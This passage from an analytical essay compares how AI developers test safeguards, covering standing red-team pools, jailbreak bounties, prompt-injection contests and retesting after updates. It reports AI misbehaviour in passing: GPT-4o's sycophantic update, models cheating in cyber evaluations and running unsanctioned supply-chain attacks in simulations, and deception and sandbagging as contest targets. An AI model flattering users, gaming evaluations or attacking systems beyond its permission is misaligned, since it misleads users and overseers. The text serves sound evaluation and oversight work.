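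A developer could find out by hiring four teams of similar ability, two that already know the system and two that do not. One team from each pair would get only the ordinary product, and the other would also get the design documents and monitoring data. All four would work the same number of hours. If the newcomers with deep access found as much as the returning team with deep access, the developer could open its files to each new group instead of keeping a standing pool. Four teams are too few to settle the question, but repeating the comparison over several launches, with different newcomers each time, would produce much better evidence than developers have published so far.

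Supporters could reply that this experiment separates access from a lasting relationship, although the two normally come together. A company is unlikely to show its list of known vulnerabilities to strangers who will leave after two weeks. Anthropic's work with the institutes grew out of consultations, so the relationship may have made the access possible.

I would not dismiss this reply, but it is only partly right.

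OpenAI gave its panel of biology experts a helpful-only model for a much more limited exercise, so a developer can grant some kinds of deep access without a long partnership. Design documents are more sensitive because they could also help an attacker against later versions.

One benefit does come from duration itself, because testers who are still under contract can attack the repaired system. Davies told The New York Times that after his team reports a problem, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". But a long relationship does not guarantee enough time for another round of testing. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's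 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### What repeat testers depend on

A private company that tests every launch may earn much of its income from one developer, so it has more to lose from a harsh report than someone who works on a single campaign. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never ties payment to results, and says that some decline the money. Declining removes the financial dependence, but the assessor still needs the developer's permission to test the next model early.

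UK AISI has public funding, so it depends on developers only for access. It cannot demand that access, as Anthropic showed by launching Mythos 5.1 without the institute's pre-release tests. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argues that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A government spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with the industry, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The reply doesn't answer his objection, because OpenAI volunteered that model.

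Testers in this position might be tempted to go easy on the companies, but AISI's publications so far show little sign of this. In September 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July it had reported cheating by models in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

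However, the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so the published findings may not be typical. Companies also do not tell the testers how they create and train their best models, which limits how well even a long-standing partner can understand those models.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it, and developers would share far less if testers could publish whatever they saw. But OpenAI's contracts suggest that deep access can reduce what testers are free to publish. In excerpts the company has made public, testers may use their work for non-commercial research if OpenAI approves the publication in writing. Under one excerpt, a model's outputs are confidential if the public cannot yet use that version when the tester wants to publish. This restriction ends at launch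 for an ordinary model, but a helpful-only version normally never launches, so the tester would still need OpenAI's permission to disclose what it produced.

In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

OpenAI points to reports that it reviewed before METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published them. These reports show that repeat testers can publish under their own names, but can't show whether OpenAI asked the testers to remove anything.

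Developers could publish more numbers without helping attackers. OpenAI says only that UK AISI submitted "more than a dozen" reports, and neither OpenAI nor Beaumont says how many hours the testers worked. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many flaws a standing pool finds per hour, or tell whether that rate rises as the testers get to know the system.

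## The case for bounties that pay for each flaw found

A developer that offers a bounty doesn't need to know how many flaws its testers find per hour, because it pays only for the flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a two-month bounty in which testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one, so Anthropic didn't have to pay the reward of up to $15,000 it had offered. If it had paid testers by the hour, at a hypothetical rate of $100, it would have spent more than $300,000.

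A bounty also reaches people whom a developer would never think of hiring. Gray Swan, which tests models for AI developers, runs a public contest site called the Arena. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A company recruiting for a standing pool would probably have looked for security researchers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that many people already hunt for jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media. Ordinary users also sometimes find flaws by accident. A reward gives both groups a reason to report what they find to the developer.

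The offer can also stay open for as long as the product exists. If an update introduces a flaw six months after launch, a bounty hunter can report it the same day, when a campaign before launch would already be over. The developer pays no rewards in months when nobody finds a flaw.

But a month with few or no reports is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the testers may have lost interest. Anthropic could tell the difference in its two-month bounty because it had estimated the hours testers spent and counted 183 active participants, defined as those who had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. A developer that records only successful reports can't tell strong safeguards from a lack of testing.

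### From report to payment

Every bounty has a scope, which defines the products covered and the kinds of flaw the developer will pay for. The scope can be very narrow. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 covered the model only in the Codex desktop app. The only task was to find one prompt that, from an empty chat, would get answers to five forbidden questions without triggering moderation.

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model behaviour because safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A fixed list of questions solves this problem, because staff only have to check whether the model answered instead of deciding what counts as a bug.

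Other flaws need different rules. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts an attack that hijacks someone's AI agent only if it works at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm". The program doesn't accept reports that merely show the model being rude.

Staff triage incoming reports by trying to reproduce each flaw, checking that it is in scope and passing it to whoever can fix it. OpenAI's safety and security teams share this work and may move reports between their programmes.

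They must also deal with duplicates. Anthropic's bounty for flaws in its code pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Under these rules, the homework tutor's developer would have paid the maths teacher once for her trick, although it worked on fractions, geometry and chemistry. She would have earned nothing if a pupil had reported it an hour earlier.

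Such rules are easier to apply to code, where engineers can often trace two crashes to the same line. Two role-play jailbreaks may look alike but work for different reasons. Testers can also lose out because of repairs they can't see. Anthropic warns that it will probably close some reports about its coding tool as duplicates if a repair project already under way would fix the problem.

Some safety bounties work more like prizes, because they guarantee payment only to the first person who succeeds. OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person to clear all five of its GPT-5.5 questions, with smaller awards at its discretion. Someone who found a second, different universal jailbreak had no guaranteed reward, even though an attacker could have used that one too. Paying for each distinct jailbreak would cost more, but it would give testers a reason to continue after somebody had won.

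### Rewards for code and rewards for behaviour

AI developers usually run separate bounties for security and safety. Security bounties pay for flaws in a company's code and infrastructure, such as a bug that exposes other customers' conversations, while safety bounties pay for harmful behaviour by the model or ways of misusing it. News reports of record payouts often refer to security bounties. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them.

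OpenAI has three programmes with very different rewards:

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Security Bug Bounty** (from April 2023) | Flaws in code and infrastructure | $20,000 at first; $100,000 from March 2025; $172,000 with bonuses from November 2026 |
| **Safety Bug Bounty** (from March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account bans | $7,500 |
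| **Bio Bounty** (ongoing from July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000, up from $25,000 |

The safety figure comes from the technology journalist Tom Quinn, and OpenAI itself announced the biology increase. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced the first increase in the security bounty. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the programme had by then rewarded 209 submissions in about two years.

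The November 2026 increase therefore applies to code. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000, and bonuses make up the rest of the new $172,000 maximum. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added a five-tier loyalty scheme and short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features. Its security bounty now encourages testers to return, as a standing pool does, and directs some of their effort to launches.

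The top security reward is now about 23 times the top reward in the Safety Bug Bounty, so someone who can do both kinds of work has a financial reason to prefer looking for flaws in code.

### Anthropic's bounties, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only bounty for safety issues in the company's released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported in August 2024 that no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbots' output. Anthropic's new programme, also by invitation, let testers attack safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic ran it with HackerOne, which manages bounties for other businesses.

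In one bounty, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions. The prototype classifiers stopped them, but also blocked too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then revised the classifiers and, from 3 to 10 February 2025, challenged the public to break them, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. The company had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions by any means. It added prizes for the other two winners and paid $55,000 in total.

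Anthropic's headline count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one level. Pay looks quite different if one counts everybody who tried:

| | Passed at least one level | Everyone who tried |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 339 | 13,960 |
| **Chats** | More than 300,000 | More than 800,000 |
| **Hours** | About 3,700 | More than 10,000 |
| **Average pay per participant** | $162 | $3.94 |
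| **Average pay per hour** | About $15 | Less than $5.50 |
| **Share who earned nothing** | 98.8% | 99.97% |

These percentages count each winning entry as one participant, although one came from a team of two. Most people probably tried the challenge out of curiosity, since the average visitor spent about 45 minutes on it and Anthropic announced no prize money until the third day. Still, someone who needed to earn a living could not have relied on this kind of work.

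The two tests were too different to show that the public found what invited experts had missed. The public faced a revised version of the classifiers and fewer questions, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic acknowledges that this feedback made the task easier than a real attack, in which the attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked.

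The next round was also by invitation, which Anthropic (2025) said would help it give testers timely feedback. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It began with people from the 2024 programme, but new researchers could apply. The round closed on 18 May 2025. Four days later, Anthropic moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, which would also cover other safety systems Anthropic might develop. The announcement gave no closing date. After three tests with fixed end dates, Anthropic had a group of invited testers who could continue from one model to the next.

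By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a bounty with "hundreds of participants" that rewarded "anyone" who found a jailbreak of concern (*Previous goals*, 2026). The latest dates it gives, 20 April to 11 September 2026, are for bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. In the October update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still lists bug bounties among its protections but does not say whether another round followed.

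### One contest or a series

Unlike an ordinary bounty, a contest has a prize fund and a deadline. In August 2025, OpenAI held one on the data science site Kaggle, with $500,000 in prizes for finding new kinds of flaw in its open-weight gpt-oss models. These included deception, sandbagging and ways a model might cheat at its task. OpenAI argued that subtle flaws call for "thousands of independent minds" (quoted in Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*).

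A contest with judges suits this kind of search because nobody can write pass-or-fail questions for flaws that nobody has yet described. But the weights were already public, so OpenAI could apply what it learned only to later models. Weedon welcomes the contest but criticises OpenAI for leaving it unclear which flaws it already knew about and how it would act on the results.

Gray Swan's Arena has held competitions since September 2024. It relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Competitors try to take control of AI agents by planting prompt injections in web pages or forum posts that the agents will read. When the Arena opened, most of its targets were chatbots, and Kahn reports that clever competitors could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day.

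Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The site's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, based on its chat channel, but only because the company has worked to keep them interested. It now offers training certificates, beginners' challenges between competitions, and a route into paid testing for clients. Some of that testing happens in private arenas, where vetted people under confidentiality agreements may attack models without safeguards.

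A single contest can attract many testers, but the organiser has to find them again for the next one. The Arena's recurring contests let Gray Swan train newcomers and pick out the best of them, so they also help recruit for a standing pool. Recurring contests seem a better use of prize money than a single large event, unless the developer has one unusual question to answer.

### The price of a browser bug

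The best-known cost figures for bounties come from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers about three years of rewards for Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or about $1,160 each. Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190, or about $3,000 each.

Each programme therefore cost a little over $190,000 a year, which might have paid for one or two full-time security researchers, including overheads. One researcher on that budget would have had to find 167 vulnerabilities a year, or more than three a week, to match Chrome's bounty, and 63 a year to match Firefox's. Finifter and colleagues conclude that both programmes compared well with hiring.

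The bounties supplemented the browsers' other security work, accounting for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

The bounties were cheap partly because the testers took the financial risk. Most people who earned anything received only one reward, and bug hunting did not usually pay as well as a full-time job. The totals also seem to leave out the cost of triage. Firefox paid a fixed amount per flaw, and its total comes to $3,000 for each, which leaves nothing for the staff who read the reports.

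These prices also don't apply to jailbreaks. OpenAI now offers $50,000 for one universal jailbreak in biology, about 43 times the average payment for a Chrome bug.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Leaving triage out of the cost of a bounty mattered less when a convincing report took effort to write. Anyone can now use a language model to produce dozens of plausible reports in an afternoon, and engineers still have to check them. The full cost of finding a valid flaw is the reward plus the cost of triage, which is the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that are valid.

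A developer that offers bounties pays to check invalid reports as well as to reward valid ones. Suppose that checking a report costs $100 and the reward is Chrome's average of $1,160. Each real flaw then costs the developer $1,660 if one report in five is valid, and $6,160 if only one in fifty is. In the second case, $4,900 of that goes to checking invalid reports.

In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).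 It promised an update in early 2027 and directed researchers to its other programmes in the meantime.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, had responded less drastically in July by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) links the change to the same problem. A split like this can protect the time of the people doing triage, because they can read reports from testers with a good record first, but a talented tester they don't know may wait longer for an answer. If reports to the public scheme go unread, the company loses outside testers like the Melbourne lawyer and is left with a standing pool.

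Demanding proof is probably a better first step. Anthropic's code bounty requires a working demonstration of every flaw, and the company may close AI-written reports of false or merely theoretical flaws. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports. Both policies give people a reason to check their reports before submitting them, and neither penalises someone who uses AI to find a real bug.

Jailbreak bounties with fixed questions should hold up better, because a made-up jailbreak fails as soon as somebody runs it. Claude graded the February 2025 challenge by comparing each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The grader wrongly refused to assess about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions. Reports of misbehaving agents are harder to check this way because somebody has to judge how much harm the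 behaviour could cause.

AI also threatens these bounties more directly, by doing the testers' job. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people who took part in its bounties between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the people had weeks or months.

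This weakens the case for paying a crowd to attack a fixed list of questions. Anthropic has not said how much the system knew about the classifiers, or whether it had learned from earlier bounty reports, so outside testers may have contributed to its success. The comparison also can't show whether the system would find a flaw that none of the questions asked about, such as GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices.

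## What happens to test results when the model is updated

Testers find flaws in a particular version of a system, and a change to its weights, instructions, safeguards, tools or settings can make a finding out of date. Ahmad and colleagues concede that risks found at one point in time in OpenAI's own campaigns "may be under-assessed or no longer reflected in an updated system or model".

An outdated report of a flaw does little harm. If an update happens to remove the flaw, the developer wastes an afternoon looking for it. Relying on an outdated result that was reassuring is much worse. If testers spend a month failing to jailbreak a model and an update then opens a way in, the developer may keep citing their results for the updated model, which nobody has tested.

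Test results can also become outdated while the system stays the same, because attackers learn. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) predicted that people who jailbreak models would probably develop techniques for getting past classifiers, which were not yet a standard protection. A developer that retests only after its own updates would miss these new techniques.

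### Five kinds of update

Changes to the weights put the most findings in doubt, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour on any subject. If the homework tutor's developer retrains it to be more encouraging, it may start giving answers to pupils who plead for them, even though it refused when the maths teacher tested it. Her trick of asking it to mark a pupil's work may no longer succeed, or may just need different wording.

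Changing the instructions takes minutes and doesn't change the model's knowledge, so a biologist's estimate of what it knows should still hold. Findings about refusals are less likely to hold. The tutor may have refused only because of one sentence in its instructions, which an employee could delete when shortening the text. New instructions can also give users new excuses. For example, if the developer tells the tutor to be gentle with upset pupils, some pupils will claim to be upset.

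An update to the safeguards mainly affects findings about jailbreaks. A retrained classifier may stop every jailbreak that testers reported but let through one that failed against the old version. It can also make the product less useful by blocking more harmless questions. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

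Safeguards can also change between testing and launch. The classifiers that Anthropic prepared for deployment in 2025 were smaller than the ones the public had attacked that February and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. The company warned that there was "no guarantee" the new classifiers would be as robust.

Giving a model new tools undermines earlier conclusions about what it cannot do, as happened with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biology results. Tools also make new flaws possible. For example, a chatbot can follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page only if it can read web pages.

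Product settings determine who can use the model, what it remembers about them and which checks apply where. Changing these settings doesn't affect findings about the model itself, but it may invalidate findings about the whole product. One wrong setting can make a good classifier useless, as with the configuration mistakes that UK AISI found in OpenAI's products. Anthropic keeps testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across its products.

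A developer can use these differences to save work, since it doesn't need to repeat a month of biology tests after a change to the settings. But one update often changes several things at once, and together they can cause behavior that none of them caused alone.

### Twelve months with four updates

In an invented example, a model is in use for 12 months. Its developer makes minor updates at months 2 and 7 and major ones at months 4 and 10. Outside testers always examine the launch version before its release. After that, the time users spend on versions that no outsider has tested depends on the arrangement:

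| Arrangement | When users have a tested version | Time on untested versions |
|---|---|---|
| **One campaign before launch** | Months 0 to 2 | 10 months |
| **Campaigns before launch and each major update** | Months 0 to 2, 4 to 7 and 10 to 12 | 5 months |
| **Standing pool that retests every update within three weeks** | All year, except the three weeks after each update | 12 weeks |

The pool leaves the least untested time, but it retests each update only after release. After each major update, users spend three weeks with a heavily changed model that a campaign would have tested beforehand. If most of the danger comes from major updates, the campaigns' five untested months on slightly changed versions could be safer than the pool's six untested weeks on heavily changed ones. A developer that can afford both could run campaigns before major updates and use the pool after minor ones. That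 would leave six weeks of untested time, all after minor updates.

The table also counts a version as untested after any change, however small. Most earlier findings probably still apply after a minor update, so the table makes the 10 months after a single campaign look worse than they are.

Three weeks may be enough time to search for jailbreaks. The four successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, which a full-time tester could work in under two weeks. Broader evaluations take longer. The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of them. Allowing four weeks instead of three would raise the pool's untested time from 12 weeks to 16.

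Real models can also change more often than the one in the example. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. A pool that took three weeks to test each one would have left the current version untested for 15 weeks, not counting minor changes. If updates arrive less than three weeks apart, the pool never finishes testing one version before the next replaces it.

Safeguards can change even faster. Anthropic found that it could produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it sometimes took days. Human testers cannot retest that quickly, so the developer has to decide which updates they should test.

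### ChatGPT agent after its release

Testers can find vulnerabilities by continuing to work after a launch, as CAISI did with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Early access had helped the institute's team learn how the system fitted together, and the team then found two vulnerabilities in the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could, in certain circumstances, have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

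At first, CAISI thought the product's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, CAISI used the flaws to build a complete attack that worked about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

If CAISI had stopped after its first assessment, OpenAI might have heard only about two apparently harmless bugs. This is a good reason to give testers more time. It is weaker evidence about the effects of updates, because OpenAI does not report that any change introduced the flaws. The flaws may already have been in the early version, in which case a longer campaign before launch could have found them.

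The repair was also an update, and OpenAI does not say whether CAISI attacked the repaired version. The details of the case come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work took place but refers readers to the companies' accounts for the results.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

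OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the updated model's maths, coding, conversation and personality, and safety evaluations that mostly covered malicious use but also questions about suicide and health. Its own experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

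Outside red teamers probably did not test this update. OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and a personality update to a year-old model does not seem to have been either.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some staff who had talked to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. It relied on the favourable results over a few people's impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

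The flattery was probably caused by a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and testing each change separately could not have shown this combined effect.

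A standing pool that retested within three weeks would have been too late. By monitoring usage and complaints, OpenAI knew something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

A pool with access before the launch might have helped, but only if OpenAI had listened to it. People who knew the models well had already warned the company. An outsider's warning might have carried more weight, or OpenAI might have overruled it too. OpenAI has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when the A/B tests look good.

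### What automated tests catch and miss

If updates come too fast for people to retest each one, developers can automate the retesting. Regression tests take little effort to repeat, so a developer can run thousands on every new version. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) recommends reusing campaign data this way for future updates.

In 2025, Anthropic used jailbreaks from bounty testing of an early version to check whether its new classifiers were as strong as the ones people had already attacked. It kept the jailbreaks that had produced detailed answers and ran them against both systems. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% and the new ones blocked 98.3%. In another automated test, which applied a variety of known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, the new classifiers blocked 99.7%.

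These are very good scores, but human testers in the same round still found several ways to extract dangerous information. The information was usually much less complete than an unprotected model would have given, and Anthropic had remedies for all of the methods. Still, a developer that looked only at the automated scores would not have known about these methods.

Anthropic also tested whether training on old attacks helps against later ones. It divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier human testing by date, used a language model to write variations on the first half, and trained a classifier on those variations. On the second half, the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier did more than memorise old jailbreaks, but the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced it. Real attackers would notice that their methods had stopped working and try something else.

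A regression test can also pass when the flaw is still there. Suppose the developer trains the tutor not to correct pupils' equations. The maths teacher's old prompts no longer get the solution, so the test passes. But a pupil who lists three possible answers and asks which is right may still get it.

Automated red teaming can repeat old prompts and also look for such variations. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that these systems often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that did not work. That criticism now looks outdated for jailbreaks, because Anthropic's system did well against its bounty participants in 2026. A system like that is also fast enough for a developer to run on every significant update.

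Automated testing still has no way to choose the right question. In April 2025, none of OpenAI's existing tests measured flattery, so running them more often would not have helped. CAISI's testers used ChatGPT agent to help find its own vulnerabilities, but they also had to reconsider their first conclusion that the flaws were harmless. Combining people and programs in this way seems more promising than using either alone.

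Automated tests can recheck known flaws without a standing pool, so there is no need to pay a biologist to retype last month's prompts. But people are still needed to notice changes that nobody expected. It is less clear whether they need to belong to a standing pool. Someone who knew the old version is more likely to notice that the new one feels different, but millions of users knew the old version too.

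### Which changes require new tests

Nine of the 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) address how often to evaluate models. Evaluations are typically set for during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA don't address frequency.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report was more specific about changes. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to reconsider the safeguards before the company deployed a new model or one that behaved significantly differently. The officer also had to do this before the company put an existing model into a new kind of product or offered a significantly new form of access, such as letting customers retrain the model. Anthropic also promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and to act within 30 days if it learned of anything that could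 seriously weaken its case for them. It has since revised its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version in effect since 8 July has separate sections on the timing of Anthropic's risk reports and on external review.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. It is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond what the industry was doing.

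The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to reassess a model if something has "materially undermined" the argument that its risks are acceptable. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a new use for the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that still apply.

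Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it has chosen in advance. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Under these rules, the developer in the 12-month example would probably run full assessments before the two major updates and automated tests for the minor ones.

The Code also requires something close to a standing pool. After release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. But the evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, so testers who earn most of their income from one company might not qualify.

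Developers don't have to involve outside evaluators if a new version is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new version must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows the weakness of this exemption. The Code came out later, but a similar update could easily qualify for the exemption today. OpenAI expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it didn't announce it, and its evaluations generally looked good. A developer that decides how much to test based on how much the model has changed may need to test the model to find out how much it has changed.

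A safer rule would require at least a short session with testers who know the previous version before every update to the weights, even if the developer expects no important change. None of these rules lists new instructions as a reason to retest, although they would count under the Code if they changed the model's behaviour enough. For new instructions, an automated test and a quick way to restore the old ones may be sufficient.

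### Finding out when a flaw first appeared

None of these cases shows how often an update changes a test result. To find out, a developer could rerun every attack from a launch campaign, including the ones that failed, after each update for a year. Repeating a campaign before each major update would probably be enough if 98% of the results stayed the same after minor ones. If a third of them changed, even two months without retesting would be hard to defend.

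The developer would also need to record when each new flaw first appeared. Software engineers do this by running the input that causes a failure on older and older versions until they find one that doesn't fail. An AI developer could do the same if it kept the old weights, instructions, safeguards, tools and settings. Because models do not always give the same answer twice, the developer would have to run each attack many times.

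Suppose a standing pool finds 20 new flaws in a year. If 18 were already in the launch version, the pool mainly benefited from having more time, and a longer campaign might have found as many. If later updates introduced 18 of them, no campaign before launch could have found those. The developer would want to know how many of those 18 its automated tests had caught first, and how long users had been exposed to the rest.

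## Whether experienced testers find more than new ones

Some testers have spent years breaking AI systems in general, and others know one particular system because they have tested it before. A developer can hire testers with general experience for a single campaign, so the case for a standing pool depends mostly on whether knowing one system well helps testers find more problems.

The maths teacher saves time when she returns to the homework tutor because she already knows it, but she has also formed habits. Pasting in a pupil's wrong answer worked last time, so she will probably start with more invented homework. A new tester who writes plays might ask for a scene in which a shopkeeper solves 3x + 5 = 20 out loud, which the teacher would never have thought to try.

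Returning testers can each find more flaws than new testers but fewer different flaws as a group. Suppose ten returning testers find 12 flaws each, but mostly the same ones, for a total of 20 different flaws. Ten new testers find only six each, but 35 different flaws in total. Anthropic's claim that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws could still be right in this case if the worst flaws were among the 20.

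### How quickly bug hunters run out of bugs

Most of the evidence comes from software bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, up to February 2016. Bug discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined. On average, the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch.

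At the end of month 12, t is 12 times as large as at the end of month 1, so the rate has fallen to 1/12^0.4, or about 37%, of its earlier level. Under this law, the total number of finds grows as t^0.6, so the first month yields (1/12)^0.6, or about 23%, of the first year's finds, compared with 8% at a steady rate.

| End of month | Rate of finds, compared with month 1 | Share of the first year's finds so far |
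|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 23% |
| **3** | 64% | 44% |
| **6** | 49% | 66% |
| **12** | 37% | 100% |

The first-month figure is approximate because the formula gives an infinite rate at the moment of launch. Adding up whole weeks instead gives about 19%. Programmes also varied a lot. Testers in Twitter's programme found bugs at an almost constant rate, while the busiest period for the social network VKontakte came months after launch.

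On these figures, a one-month campaign would miss about three quarters of what a year of testing finds. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it isn't evidence that the same testers should do it.

The decline happens both because hunters find the easy bugs first, so the remaining ones take longer, and because hunters leave. The formula doesn't separate these two causes. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each new programme launched in a month reduced reports to each existing programme by about 1.2 that month. Leaving made financial sense because a hunter's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the rewards for later bugs rose.

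Paying members of a standing pool by the hour removes much of the second cause but does not affect the first. The pool's finds should therefore decline more slowly than 1/t^0.4, though the HackerOne data can't show by how much.

In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson plotted the reports to six programmes over time and concluded that, after an initial spike, hunters found bugs at a fairly constant rate. This is closer to the later HackerOne data than it seems, because under the decay law the rate falls by only 24% between month 12 and month 24, which would be hard to see on a chart of cumulative reports. Companies also keep changing their software, which gives hunters new bugs to find.

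### Many hunters, or a few good ones

Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Most find few, and among the more productive, each time the number of bugs doubles, the share of researchers who find at least that many falls to about a third. The paper gives the limit as about 40 rewarded bugs in the text but about 400 in a caption, so it isn't clear which is right.

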